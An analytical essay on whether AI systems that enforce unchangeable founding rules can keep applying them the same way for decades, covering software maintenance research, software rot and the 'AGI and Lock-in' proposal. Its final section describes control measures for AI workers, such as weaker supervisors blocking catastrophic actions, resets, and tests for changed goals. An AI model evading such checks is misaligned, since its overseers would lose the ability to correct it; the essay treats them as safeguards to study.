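# Software maintenance and the meaning of rules enforced by AI over decades

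## What has to stay the same when an AI enforces fixed rules

An AI enforcer is an AI system, or a set of them, that decides cases under a body of rules and acts on its decisions, for example by issuing licences, ordering seizures, or sending out police or robots. Founding rules are rules that a ruler or a constitutional assembly sets at the start and intends to keep unchanged forever. Together they are meant to produce a legal order that works exactly the same way after sixty years as on its first day. Whether that is possible depends partly on AI and partly on software maintenance, because any system that runs for decades needs repairs, and a repair can change what the system does.

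*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, sketches how such an enforcer might work. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any task a person can. A government would first train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. It would then either let the AGI run the country or build all police and military machines to obey the constitution and consult the AGI wherever the constitution is unclear. The government would store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its answers, at several sites. It could later reload the original AGI at any time to check whether the AIs then in use still had their original goals. Forethought compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton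 to explain the US Constitution, instead of leaving the job to the Supreme Court.

Founders die, and Forethought points out that they have never been able to determine their successors' values. Successors can also use a law for a new purpose without changing its words. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890 to break up business trusts that acted "in restraint of trade", but corporations later persuaded federal courts that union organising was in restraint of trade too. Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015) call this process conversion in *Drift and conversion*, and Galvin and Hacker add that the people who carry out a policy often bring conversion about by reinterpreting ambiguous rules. Software is appealing because it seems immune to these changes. A file of weights does not retire or adopt the opinions of a younger generation, and with ordinary care a copy from year sixty will match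 the original bit for bit.

### Text, stored system and applied rule

A founder might want to preserve any of three things: the written text of the rule, the stored system (the software and weights that enforce it), or the applied rule, meaning the decision the system gives in each case. People live under the applied rule. If the text and weights both survived intact, but in year sixty the system was closing down publishers of a kind the founders meant to leave alone, the founders would hardly call that a success. A change in the applied rule while the written rule stays the same is a reinterpretation, whoever or whatever causes it.

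A founding rule might say that nobody may operate a printing press without a licence. Malaysia's *Printing Presses and Publications Act 1984*, for example, forbids anyone to keep or use a printing press without a licence from the minister, with a penalty of up to three years in prison (in the text as of September 2012). The Act is still in use. The Star's *110 probe papers opened under Printing Presses Act this year* (2026) reports that the authorities had opened 110 investigations under it by late June, though some may not involve a press, because the Act also covers newspapers and banned publications.

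In the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed that situations do not come already labelled as instances of a rule, so somebody has to label them. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) revisits Hart's 1958 debate with Lon Fuller about how far the words of a rule help with this, using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart held that a rule has a core of clear applications and a penumbra of uncertain ones, while Fuller replied that the language of a rule can never determine an outcome by itself. On Hart's account, a rule about printing presses clearly covers a newspaper's rotary press, but whether it covers an office printer is open. On Fuller's account, we cannot decide even the case of the rotary press until we have some idea what the rule is for. Both accounts imply that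 preserving a rule's wording is not enough to preserve the decisions made under it.

Longer definitions help less than expected. Legislators have tried at least three for this rule. The one in force in the Australian Capital Territory (ACT Government, 1977) defined printing by technique, as making impressions with inked types, blocks, plates, stencils or lithographic stones, and excluded typewriters. A laser printer uses none of these, so it arguably falls outside the definition. The Hong Kong Government's *Printers and Publishers Ordinance* (1927), as amended in 1933, used function instead. It covered every machine apparently intended for reproducing words, pictures or signs on paper or cloth, which certainly includes a laser printer. Malaysia's schedule uses speed, listing letterpress, lithography, gravure, intaglio "or any other process of printing" capable of 1,000 impressions an hour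 or more.

The Malaysian line is the most instructive of the three, because a number looks like something that cannot drift. The first HP LaserJet, which according to HPE's *HP LaserJet Printer* went on sale in March 1984, printed 8 pages a minute, or 480 an hour, well under the line. Alphr's *The HP LaserJet Story* records that by 1997 the office model printed 17 a minute, or 1,020 an hour, and by 2004 some exceeded 55 a minute. (Malaysian offices were not breaking the law, since the Act exempts documents that a business prints in its ordinary course.) A definition that had separated printing works from offices came to cover both, though nobody had changed it. Hacker and colleagues call this drift, when people keep a rule the same but its effects change because its surroundings do. Their example is the US minimum wage, which is not linked to inflation and so loses value whenever Congress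 does nothing.

The same thing can happen to a stored AI system, even if it is frozen. Write *f* for the frozen system and *C*(*t*) for the cases that reach it in year *t*. Freezing *f* fixes its answer to any given description of a case (leaving aside any randomness in how the system runs), so in that sense it cannot come to apply a rule differently. But *C*(*t*) can still change. When new kinds of machine arrive, *f* returns an answer for each of them that no founder chose or examined.

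The meaning of descriptions changes too. In the Australian text of 1977, the "printer" of a newspaper is the person who manages and controls the press. A few years later, "printer" usually meant a machine on a desk. An inspector who reports an unlicensed printer on the second floor means a person in the founding year but a machine in year thirty, and a frozen enforcer can interpret the report only in the founding year's language.

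The founders probably could not have thought of all this in advance. Zeifert, in *Rethinking Hart*, quotes the philosopher Friedrich Waismann on what he called open texture: we limit a concept in the directions that matter to us at the time, and always leave it undefined in others. People who have never seen a website, for example, have no settled view on whether running one amounts to operating a press.

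### Patches, retraining and platform migration

So far nobody has repaired anything. Maintenance adds a further source of change, because it alters *f* itself. It comes in three forms.

A patch is a small change to a running system, usually to correct a fault. A security hole or a run of plainly wrong decisions can prompt one. Retraining means training an AI model further or replacing it with a newly trained one. This is usually done because the world has changed since the model's training data was collected, making its answers about recent things unreliable. Forethought's scheme allows for retraining. The AGIs that do the daily work "learn and update their neural weights over time", and the stored original is used to check them.

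Platform migration means moving the system to new hardware, a new operating system, a new programming language or a new base model (the general-purpose model from which developers build a specialised one). The cause is usually outside the system, such as a manufacturer ending support for the hardware or the people who know the old language retiring. In *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covers eleven old systems in urgent need of replacement. Eight use outdated programming languages, four have unsupported hardware or software, and seven run with known security weaknesses. The weaknesses at the Environmental Protection Agency cannot be patched, so they force a migration. A new base model also has to be trained for its task, so many migrations involve retraining.

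The eleven systems are between 23 and 60 years old, and the oldest is at the Department of Defense. Running an enforcer for 60 years is therefore within the range of what governments already do with software.

### Sixty years of the printing-press rule

In this example, technology changes over the sixty years as it did from 1965 to 2025, which avoids guessing at future inventions, and an imaginary AI enforcer is in place from the start. A trained model reads sales records and inspectors' reports and decides whether someone is operating a printing press. Ordinary software around the model keeps the register of licences and sends out seizure orders. The founders train the model on the printing works of their day. The written rule that nobody may operate a printing press without a licence never changes.

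Office printers arrive in year 19. They put words on paper in quantity, so the enforcer classes them as presses, and hospitals and accountants receive seizure orders. The maintainers regard this as a fault, and most people would agree. In year 20 they write a patch that makes the enforcer ignore any machine slower than 1,000 impressions an hour. A tenants' association that prints 400 copies of a newsletter on a laser printer at 480 pages an hour would have lost the machine before the patch, but now needs no licence.

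A different patch would have dealt with the hospitals just as well. In October 1934 the Hong Kong Government Gazette (1934) carried a regulation that exempted machines not designed for the printing trade, unless someone used them in place of a printer's press in order to publish books, newspapers or pamphlets. Under that wording the accountants keep their printers and the tenants' association still needs a licence. Both patches answer the complaint that prompted them, and they disagree about the newsletter, which nobody had complained about. (The speed limit will not even hold its own meaning for long, since the association's next printer, in year 32, does 1,020 pages an hour.)

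By then the web exists, but the model was trained on text written before it and gives erratic answers to reports about servers and online newspapers. The maintainers retrain it on recent writing so that it can interpret inspectors' reports. The test case is an unlicensed news site with fifty thousand readers and no paper edition. The old model found no press, because no machine was making impressions on anything. But in recent writing "the press" often means news organisations in any medium, and people "publish" by putting a page online. The retrained model might well classify whoever runs the server as operating a press. The maintainers meant to teach the model what a website was, but they may also have extended the licensing rule to the web. One can defend the result as faithful to the rule's purpose, if that purpose was to control mass publication, or attack it as a new rule in the old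 wording.

Real lawmakers can adapt more easily because they can pass new laws or amend old ones. Tamil Murasu's report on the licensing of social media in Malaysia says that since 1 January 2026, platforms with at least eight million users there count as licensed under the country's communications laws, and so come under the regulator. This separate measure meant that the press law did not have to be extended to social media. Malaysia's parliament had also amended the Press Act in 1987 and 2012, and the minister may change the schedule containing its speed limit by a notice in the official gazette. Founding rules do not allow such changes, at least to the text. If new cases keep arising and the text cannot change, all the pressure to adapt falls on the applied rule.

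In year 58 the maker of the enforcer's hardware ends its support, and the maintainers move everything to a new platform. The old register had one entry for each machine. The new one has one entry for each operator, with that operator's machines listed underneath. This design is tidier, and engineers tend to make such changes during a migration without seeking legal advice. Text-generating software has recently become common, and a company uses it to write a different leaflet for every street in a city. It prints the leaflets on forty cheap desktop machines, each producing 480 pages an hour. Under the old system, each machine counted separately and was below the limit. The new system adds up the operator's total capacity, which is 19,200 pages an hour, and requires a licence.

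The newsletter, the news site and the leaflets are all decision flips, which are cases that two versions of a system decide differently under the same written rule. These examples are invented, so they show only that each kind of maintenance could produce a flip. How often it does so in practice would have to be measured.

### Where the views divide

None of the maintainers in this story wanted a different rule, and that assumption of good faith holds for the whole inquiry. A programmer who secretly wants to free the newspapers, or to silence them, poses a problem of security and loyalty, which founders have always worried about. The harder case for an AI enforcer is when everyone is trying to keep the rule as it was and any change comes from the maintenance itself.

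What a founder can hope for then depends on whether the system's owners could leave it unchanged for sixty years and, if they can't, whether each change alters the rule the system applies.

One view is that software in use has to keep changing, and that what it does in practice will change too. This view draws on the laws of software evolution, which the computer scientist Meir Lehman began to formulate in the 1970s. A second view is that AI systems could hold rules fixed. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) supports this view by arguing that an institution could store the original mind without loss and bring it back to judge new cases. A third view is that the rule can stay the same even though the system will have to change, as long as maintainers manage each change and check the new version's decisions against the old one's.

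## The view that software in use has to keep changing

Meir Lehman joined IBM in 1964 to help build computers. Four years later the company asked him to study how its programmers worked. *On the evolution of Lehman's Laws* (Godfrey and German, 2013) reports that he found the programmers judged their productivity by lines of code per day and tests passed, and that it was rising on these measures. Lehman thought that productivity over the whole life of a product had probably gone down. He and a colleague, Laszlo Belady, began to follow large programs from one release to the next, especially OS/360, the operating system of IBM's mainframes.

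In his first job, in 1941, Lehman had repaired radios by replacing faulty components. Software has no components that wear out, yet maintaining it was becoming more and more expensive. Lehman argued that a program stays the same while the world around it changes, and that much of maintenance consists of catching up. If he was right, an AI enforcer will need changes no matter how well its founders build it.

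### S-type and E-type programs

In 1980 Lehman divided programs into classes according to what makes them acceptable. An S-type program only has to satisfy a formal specification. For example, one can prove that a routine sorts licence numbers into ascending order, and no later change in the world can make it incorrect. An E-type program mechanises "a human or societal activity" or, in Lehman's later and wider wording, deals with a problem in the real world. It is acceptable as long as people are satisfied with its results. Lehman also defined a P-type between the two, but Lehman and Ramil (2001), in *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management*, set it aside because such programs could be classed as S-type or E-type.

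An AI enforcer is an E-type program on either wording, since licensing printing presses is a societal activity. A founder could make parts of it S-type by writing the founding rules as a formal specification and proving that the software satisfies it. For example, one can prove that the software gives the right answer when it applies the speed limit from year 20 to a given number. But somebody had to decide that speed was what mattered, and something has to supply the number. A printer may have one speed in the manufacturer's brochure, another in draft quality and a third when it prints on both sides.

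Lehman and Ramil make the same point in general terms. They recommend building large systems out of S-type "bricks", but add that a brick takes on E-type characteristics once it operates in the real world as part of a working system. Even a compiler, which usually has a formal specification, has to change when the programming language it translates changes.

### The eight laws

Lehman began stating his observations as laws in 1974, and by 1996 there were eight. The table gives a shortened version of the wording in Lehman and Ramil.

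| Law | Year | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing change | 1974 | An E-type system needs continual adaptation, or it becomes less and less satisfactory in use |
| Increasing complexity | 1974 | The system becomes more complex as it evolves, unless someone works to prevent this |
| Self-regulation | 1974 | The process by which E-type systems evolve regulates itself |
| Conservation of organisational stability | 1978 | The average rate of work on a system tends to stay constant over its life, or over long stretches of it |
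| Conservation of familiarity | 1978 | The amount by which a system grows tends to decline over time |
| Continuing growth | 1991 | A system has to keep gaining functions if its users are to stay satisfied |
| Declining quality | 1996 | Quality appears to decline unless maintainers rigorously adapt the system to changes in its surroundings |
| Feedback system | 1996 | The process of evolution is a feedback system with many levels, loops and participants |

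Lehman's *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* dates the two laws of 1978 to a 1980 paper. Critics objected to the word "law" because the laws describe something people do and could presumably stop doing. Lehman replied that the causes lie in organisations and markets, outside programmers' control, so programmers have to accept them much as a shopkeeper accepts supply and demand.

This view is based on the law of continuing change. Lehman compares the growth of software to that of an organism, except that an organism grows mainly because of internal pressures, while software changes because of a mismatch with its surroundings. The software causes part of this mismatch, since people work differently once they have it. If maintainers resist the pressure to adapt the software, satisfaction with it falls.

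Under the law of increasing complexity, adapting software makes it more complex unless maintainers work to simplify it. They lay one change on top of another, and later changes fit the original design less and less well. A system of *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might affect each other. That is 4,950 pairs for 100 parts and 19,900 for 200, so doubling the parts roughly quadruples the connections that a careful maintainer has to think about. Simplifying the structure takes time that maintainers could spend on new functions, but if they skip this work, complexity slows them down later. Lehman expected growth to slow in either case.

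A program's quality can decline in Lehman's sense even if the program has no faults, because users compare it with newer products and expect more of it, and because the environment it was written for changes. This is why the law refers to how quality appears. An enforcer that gives exactly the same answers as it did in year one can get worse in this sense every year.

Feedback was the last of the eight to become a law, though Lehman had noticed it around 1971, and Godfrey and German think it should have come first because it runs through all the others. Users who want more functions push a system to grow, and managers who see trouble hold it back. Lehman saw both in the growth curve of OS/360, which rippled around a steady trend until release 20, when the system grew too much at once and its later growth became erratic. The computer scientist Władysław Turski turned this into a formula. If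 *S* is the size of the system in modules and *E* is the effort that goes into a release, then

*S*(new) = *S*(old) + *E* / *S*(old)²

The same effort adds a quarter as much to a system twice as large. If effort stays constant, size grows roughly as the cube root of the number of releases, so doubling the size takes about eight times as many releases. On this account, managers cannot simply choose a different growth rate, because their decisions in one place have consequences elsewhere that later affect them.

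### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

In the late 1980s Lehman added an argument that does not depend on growth curves and matters more for fixed rules than the curves do. The real world has an unlimited number of properties and a program is finite, so its programmers must leave nearly everything out. By leaving something out, they assume that it makes no difference. Every E-type program therefore contains what Lehman and Ramil call an "infinite assumption set".

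Some of these assumptions are deliberate, as when the designers of an air traffic control system limit its scope. Others go unnoticed. Lehman and Ramil give the example of particle accelerator control software whose developers had overlooked the moon's gravitational pull. Programmers who stored years as two digits were assuming, in effect, that nobody would run their programs in 2000. Individual programmers make many more assumptions as they work and document few of them.

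All of these assumptions may be true on the first day, but some become false as the world changes, even if nobody touches the code. Lehman called the result the principle of software uncertainty, meaning that nobody can be sure what an E-type program will do next in the real world, or even say where the uncertainty lies. Neither years of faultless operation nor a formal proof can guarantee its behavior. The argument requires only that there are more assumptions than anyone can list and that some of the unlisted ones will fail. It therefore holds even if one disputes the word "infinite" because most of the assumptions (that gravity will continue, say) are in no danger.

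The printing-press enforcer relied on many assumptions, including that a machine that prints in quantity belongs to someone in the printing trade, and that reaching fifty thousand readers takes paper. Office printers made the first assumption false, and the web made the second false. Lehman's argument explains why, over time, a frozen enforcer tends to receive cases its founders never considered, because they could consider only a limited number of situations.

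Lehman and Ramil recommend that developers record their assumptions and review the list regularly. This would have revealed some of the problems. A maintainer who read "all presses belong to printing works" in year 18 might have noticed the new machines in the shops. The list would not have helped with the web, because nobody in the founding year would have thought to write down that publishing requires paper.

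Even if the founders could stop technology altogether, the enforcer's environment would still change. Lehman said that "the moment you install that program, the environment changes", and an enforcer's purpose is to change behaviour. Suppose that nobody invents anything after year 20 and the limit of 1,000 impressions an hour is in force. Manufacturers notice that customers want machines that need no licence, and they bring out a model that prints 990 pages an hour. A pamphleteer who would once have bought one fast press buys five of these. The enforcer learned to recognise publishers from sales records of large machines, so it now finds hardly any publishers.

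Inspectors complain, so the maintainers write a patch that adds up all the machines at one address. The pamphleteer moves three of the printers to his sister's flat. The maintainers then count relatives' machines together, and two brothers who run unrelated shops find that they need a licence. Everyone on the government's side has been trying to enforce the old rule, but after a few years the enforcer is making decisions about addresses and families, which the founding text does not mention. The example is invented, but nobody in it behaves unusually. Sealing the country off from new technology would therefore not be enough to keep the enforcer's cases the same.

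### How the laws have fared in tests

Lehman's evidence was thin. He had about twenty data points for the best-documented system, and he later admitted that "a strong intuition" had played a part in his calling the results laws. When he and Ramil compared the eight laws with data from industrial partners, six were broadly consistent with it. They were still investigating the law of organisational stability, and the data neither supported nor contradicted the law of declining quality. The lack of evidence on declining quality is awkward because that law describes what happens to a system whose maintainers do not keep up.

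Open-source software later gave researchers much longer histories to study. *Towards a better understanding of software evolution* (Neamtiu, Xie and Chen, 2011) tested all eight laws on nine programs written in C, which had 705 official releases and 108 years of history between them. Only continuing change and continuing growth held for every program. The most extreme case of growth was Samba, which lets Windows and Unix computers work together. Its main program grew from 5,514 lines of code in 1993 to more than a million in 2009.

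The result for continuing change is weaker than it sounds. The researchers tested whether the number of changes was greater than zero in programs they had chosen because developers were still actively maintaining them, so any other result would have been strange. They did not test the other half of the law, that a program becomes less satisfactory if it is not adapted, but they found some evidence for it by accident. Their tools could not process versions of the mail program Sendmail from before October 1993, which depended on outdated libraries and compilers, even though the files themselves had presumably not changed.

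For the remaining laws the results were mixed or negative:

- Total complexity rose in all nine programs, as one would expect when programs grow. But the coupling between modules, measured against the number of possible connections, fell in eight of the nine.
- Neither the number of defects nor their density rose over time in any program, which counts against declining quality. (Neamtiu and colleagues caution that bug reports also depend on how many people use a program.)
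- The rate of work was not constant in any program, and growth per release did not settle down or decline as the law of familiarity requires.
- Size followed Turski's cube-root curve when the researchers counted by releases. When they measured growth against calendar time, most of the programs did not slow down as the model predicts.

It is hard to know how much the first two results should count against Lehman, because both laws contain an "unless". If complexity or quality held steady, he could answer that the maintainers must have done the necessary work. That protects the laws from refutation but makes them less informative.

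Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Neamtiu and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis by Fernández-Ramil and colleagues, which found that the laws of continuing change, continuing growth and feedback applied to open-source programs. The other five laws were either contradicted by the evidence or too difficult to verify. Lawrence had already found little support for any law except the first in 1982. Godfrey and German add that self-regulation and the two conservation laws suit the older style of development, in which a stable team worked to a fixed schedule, whereas open-source projects publish a release whenever someone thinks it worthwhile.

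The part of Lehman's work that has survived is the fairly modest claim that people who keep using a program keep changing it, and add more than they remove. Many projects keep a maintenance branch, which receives mostly bug fixes, while new ideas go into a separate development branch. Users who prefer stability choose the maintenance branch. Samba's development branch grew much faster than linearly, but its maintenance branches grew linearly at most. A founder would want the enforcer on a maintenance branch, where change is slower but does not stop.

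### Who the user of an enforcer is

Under the law of continuing change, a system must either adapt or become less satisfactory, and the law does not rule out the second option. Companies seldom choose it because their customers would leave. Whether a ruler could let a system become less satisfactory depends on whose satisfaction counts.

The people who live under the enforcer are not its customers. An accountant who loses a printer cannot switch to a different government's licensing system, and a complaint has an effect only if an official takes it up. The founders are more like customers. Lehman observed that "as your needs change, your criteria for satisfaction change", but the founders' needs stop changing when they die. If the only satisfaction that counts is that of founders who wanted the same decisions forever, the pressure Lehman describes is much weaker.

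The pressure to change the software does not disappear, because living people still have to operate the system. Inspectors send it reports, courts or police carry out its orders, and officials answer for the results. When the enforcer seizes the printers of every hospital in the country, these people want a patch. A ruler could order them to put up with the problem. How long they would do so depends more on politics than on software, but a government that has built its whole licensing system around one program will probably not tolerate paralysed hospitals for the sake of consistency.

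The answer also depends on what the founders wanted. If they wanted identical decisions about rotary presses and lithographic stones, a frozen enforcer serves them as well in year sixty as in year one, even though such machines have become rare. But it serves them worse every year if they wanted control over mass publication, because publishing has moved away from the machines it regulates. These founders have the same reason to want changes as any dissatisfied customer, but they are no longer there to say which changes they would accept.

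A second gap between the laws and the enforcer is that the tests count changes in code, while a founder cares about changes in decisions. In the nine programs, developers changed the inner workings of functions between 15 and 30 times as often as they changed the functions' signatures, which specify their inputs and outputs. Godfrey and German point out that device drivers, the code that operates hardware such as printers and screens, make up more than 60 per cent of the source code of the Linux kernel. These drivers are mostly independent of one another and connect to the rest of the kernel through a narrow interface. A program can evidently grow a great deal while still doing its old work in the old way.

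A small change to the code can also greatly change a rule's effect. If a maintainer lowers the speed limit from 1,000 to 400 pages an hour, only one number changes, but every office with a printer that does 480 pages an hour now needs a licence. Retraining may involve no change to the code, since the new weights run on the same software as the old ones. A retrained enforcer could therefore count as unchanged on the measures that Neamtiu and colleagues used.

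Measuring how much maintenance changes a rule's interpretation would require running the old and new versions of the software on the same cases and counting the decisions that differ. None of these studies did that. They are good evidence that an enforcer will need a lot of maintenance, but hardly any evidence of how that maintenance affects the rule. This gap matters less for the assumptions argument, which concerns what a program does in a changed world and does not depend on counting lines of code.

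### Hanson's claim that complex systems decay

Lehman thought maintainers could reduce a system's complexity if they worked at it. Robin Hanson, an economist who once developed systems for Lockheed and NASA, thinks this rarely works for long. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he argues that complex systems decay because they adapt. An owner with enough money can keep a car in nearly original condition indefinitely by replacing whatever wears out. But when a firm, a legal system or a large program adapts to new conditions, the changes are seldom separate parts that someone could later replace, and the system becomes more fragile and harder to adapt again. Hanson allows for exceptions among systems that are small and simple, have stable surroundings or receive "crazy amounts of redesign effort".

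Hanson applies this to the kind of AI that a founder would want. Some people imagine a "super-smart hyper-consistent eternal mind" that improves itself indefinitely, makes commitments and preserves its values. He expects they have not thought enough about rot.

One commenter objected that the word "rot" covers two different problems, an ageing body's failure to stay the same and an ageing company's failure to change with its market. A reply, apparently from Hanson, added a third kind, the fragility that comes from repeated attempts to adapt. All three could affect an enforcer. Its hardware could fail, its assumptions could become false, or patches for those assumptions could pile up until people are afraid to add more.

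The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2015) disagrees with the whole idea in *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?* He points to Linux, which Linus Torvalds wrote to run on one type of personal computer. About 14,000 programmers have since contributed to it, the code has grown to over 20 million lines, and Lemire considers it thousands of times more flexible than the original. He credits modular design, testing and other techniques that let people change one part without understanding the rest. He argues that if adaptation damaged software, the most heavily modified programs would be the most fragile, and he believes the opposite is true. He sees no reason why an AI could not be practically immortal.

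Hanson answered almost a year later, in *Why Does Software Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias. He distinguishes content, which people can add or change without disturbing the rest of a system, from architecture, which they cannot. He suggests that Linux and similar programs last because their core architecture still suits the problem, so nearly all changes are to content. When its surroundings require a different architecture, a large system mostly cannot adapt, and somebody has to start from scratch.

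Lemire has the stronger argument about survival, since it is difficult to say in advance which changes will count as architecture, and an explanation that can be made to fit every long-lived program explains little. But his examples offer little reassurance to a founder, because a system can last a very long time without still applying its original rules. Linux lasted by becoming something its author had not planned, and the AI that Lemire has in mind would "keep on learning and expanding".

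### The reply from neural networks

Hanson drew most of his examples from organisms, organisations and hand-written software. A commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that neural networks are different. A hand-written program may not run if a single character is deleted, and a programmer has to pass through many broken versions to get from one working version to a very different one. Training changes a network's weights a little at a time, and after each step the network still gives answers, only slightly different ones. A network that has learned one task can therefore move gradually towards another and use what it already knows. The commenter added that human brains improve for decades while taking on one new task after another, and attributed their eventual decline to the ageing of cells, which also affects livers and muscles.

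The answers, again apparently Hanson's, were that networks have less architecture than ordinary programs but still have some, and that they had not yet dealt with systems as complex as those he had in mind. Humans are the best learners we know of, yet the systems they build and adapt still become fragile. He expected networks to have the same trouble if they began to design their own architectures.

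That exchange dates from about 2016. Networks have since taken on far more complex work, so the point about their lack of experience is now much weaker. The point about architecture still matters, because experimenters have found that some networks gradually lose the ability to learn when training continues over a long series of tasks. Neither side has settled whether a careful retraining schedule could keep a network adaptable for sixty years.

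Even if the reader was right, what keeps the network working may be bad for the rule. When a patch breaks a hand-written enforcer, licences stop arriving and somebody investigates. A network that retraining has shifted slightly still issues licences and seizure orders, but a few of them differ from those it would have issued before, and the most obvious sign of a change, a breakdown, is missing.

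### Drift and replacement

Lehman mostly describes gradual change, whereas Hanson expects people to abandon a system eventually. *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock*, Scalable Path's 2025 write-up of a podcast interview with him, quotes him as saying that heavily modified systems get harder to change usefully "and we throw them away". It also reports his view that very few last 40 to 50 years without a complete rebuild. Some do, and the oldest of the American federal systems mentioned earlier is about 60 years old. On Hanson's estimate, a legal order lasting 60 years would have to replace its enforcer once, and one meant to last a thousand years would have to do so twenty or more times.

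The advantage of gradual change is that most decisions carry over by default. Maintainers alter one part and the rest works as before, including the parts that nobody understands any longer. The danger is that the rule can change through a series of patches, each too small for anyone to object to. A replacement keeps nothing unless its builders put it in. They have to work out what the old enforcer did, and why, from the written rule, the old decisions and the surviving documents. Lehman's unrecorded assumptions are a particular problem here, because some of them may have been keeping the rule as it was.

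Suppose that in year 58 the maintainers build a new printing-press enforcer instead of moving the old one to a new platform. In the old code they find the line with the speed limit. Its writers retired long ago, no document mentions the hospitals, and the founding rule contains no such limit. A conscientious builder could follow the text of the rule and remove the line as an old mistake, in which case hospitals would again lose their slow printers. The builder could also follow established practice and keep the line as part of the rule that people have lived under for 38 years.

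Replacement at least happens at a known time. It needs a budget and a team, and founders can require in advance that the new enforcer pass some comparison with the old one before it takes over. But Hanson points out that complete rewrites often fail because the old system keeps changing while the new one is being built, so the builders of a new enforcer might copy decisions that are already out of date. Developers can instead replace an old system piece by piece until nothing of it remains. Hanson accepts that this works but thinks it only delays the end, and for a founder it turns a replacement back into a long series of small changes.

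In *The Age of Em*, Hanson considered a different remedy for minds that are software copies of human brains. He guessed that such minds would become fragile after a few centuries of experience, and that their owners would then replace them with fresh copies of scanned young humans. The founders of an enforcer could do much the same by discarding the patched version and restarting the original. That would restore the founding decisions, but the enforcer would have no experience of later inventions such as office printers and websites.

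## The view that AI systems could hold rules fixed

A restarted copy of the original AI would know nothing about office printers, but somebody could explain them to it. *AGI and Lock-in*, which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman first posted in October 2022 and Forethought published on its site a year later, describes an institution that would rely on this. Newer systems would do the daily work of enforcement. Whenever a case was unclear, the institution would start a fresh copy of the original AI, describe the case to it and follow its ruling.

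The paper makes three claims, all assuming that AGI exists. First, people could preserve detailed values and goals far into the future without losing any information. Second, they could build institutions out of AI systems that would, with high probability, pursue those goals faithfully until something external stopped them. Third, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up and arm such an institution, it could last for at least millions of years. Finnveden and colleagues stress that these are claims about feasibility. They say little about how likely anyone is to try, and they acknowledge that almost nobody may want an institution whose goal its creators could not later change.

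Holden Karnofsky described the idea slightly earlier, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021). He suggested keeping copies of anything important to undo any change to it, and imagined virtual worlds that reset themselves whenever a key feature changed. He relied partly on informal notes by Riedel and said he was far from confident in the reasoning. *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail.

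A founder who thinks in decades needs only a small part of the paper's claim about duration to be true. But sixty years was long enough for laser printers and the web to arrive, so the founder still faces the difficult problem of applying an old goal to a changed world.

### A stored judge

Finnveden and colleagues note that we cannot tell what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about the dilemmas that new technologies raise, because they did not record enough of their views. A stored AI mind could hold far more of this information. The founders of a rule would train an AI and discuss with it at length how to interpret the rule in all sorts of edge cases. They could also give it a great deal of data about themselves, from which it could predict what they would have thought about a case that nobody had raised. The founders of the printing-press rule, for example, could tell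 the AI that they wanted control over mass publication and did not care about accountants' paperwork, neither of which is in the written rule.

The institution then has to protect the judge from damage. The simplest method is to keep several copies and compare them. Answering a reader's question about storage, Finnveden assumed a failure rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, a figure for working memory, which he thinks is less reliable than a solid-state drive. At that rate, a single unprotected copy of a model with a trillion 16-bit weights would pick up about 240 wrong bits a day. If maintainers instead keep three copies, compare them daily and correct any bit on which one copy disagrees with the other two, an error survives only if the same bit fails in two copies on the same day. The chance of even one such error in sixty years is about 1 in 4,000, and with five copies it is negligible.

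More efficient codes give the same protection with much less extra storage. The institution can also manage errors in computation by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common result. A calculation of *w* operations then takes roughly *w* log *w* operations. All of this assumes that failures are independent, which is false if an earthquake hits the building, so the institution also keeps copies at distant sites.

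Copies alone are not enough. Finnveden points out that error correction cannot save a hard drive that has lost its magnetism, so he prefers hardware that people regularly service, copying the data to a new drive when an old one is about to fail. Even storage therefore needs maintenance, but this maintenance doesn't change the data. This is the strongest part of the argument, and Formation Research, a group that works on preventing harmful lock-in, fully accepts it.

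The judge must also have the right goal, and nobody yet knows how to reliably give an advanced AI an intended goal. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem, because human-level AI would be enough and an institution without rivals could use slow and expensive methods. The AI's goal also wouldn't have to match the intended one exactly. If the goal is to prevent the use of weapons of mass destruction, they suggest, it may not matter that the AI decides some edge cases differently from its creators, as long as it stops every flagrant violation.

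That tolerance is reasonable for weapons, but it makes the claim weaker than a founder might think. The tenants' newsletter and the forty desktop printers are also edge cases, so an institution could keep its goal stable by the paper's standard and still produce most of the reversed decisions in the printing-press story.

### Consulting the original

Suppose this arrangement exists in year 19, when office printers reach the shops, and the working enforcer is unsure what to do about them. The institution starts several copies of the founding judge and briefs each one differently. One reads a sales brochure, another reads an inspector's report, and a third looks at samples of what offices print. Some copies also advise on how to brief the others. They discuss the case and agree on a ruling, which the working enforcer applies. The institution then shuts the copies down, so none runs long enough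 to develop new opinions.

This would be considerably better than what the maintainers had before. The rule didn't specify whether to patch the enforcer with a speed limit or an exemption for office machines. A judge given the founders' reasons for the rule could make that choice for them and also determine what should happen to the newsletter.

The working systems still have to learn about the world, and might drift as they do so. The paper has several safeguards against this:

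- The institution often resets them to a state that it has thoroughly tested.
- When a task requires long experience, less experienced systems supervise. They may not understand everything the worker does, but they can block anything catastrophic.
- When a system needs a new skill, researchers look for the smallest change to a trusted AI that would provide it, and then test the result.
- Testers put copies through simulated crises and, if the technology allows, inspect their internal computations for signs of a changed goal.

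The testers might be affected by whatever changed the system they are testing. Finnveden and colleagues reply that only a few need to notice and report the problem, after which the institution can reset everyone involved. They also suspect that if an institution has a complicated goal, having its workers aim at whatever the judge would decide would work better than giving each worker its own version of the values. Supervisors can check a worker's predictions against the judge's rulings, and a worker that does not know the answer has a reason to ask.

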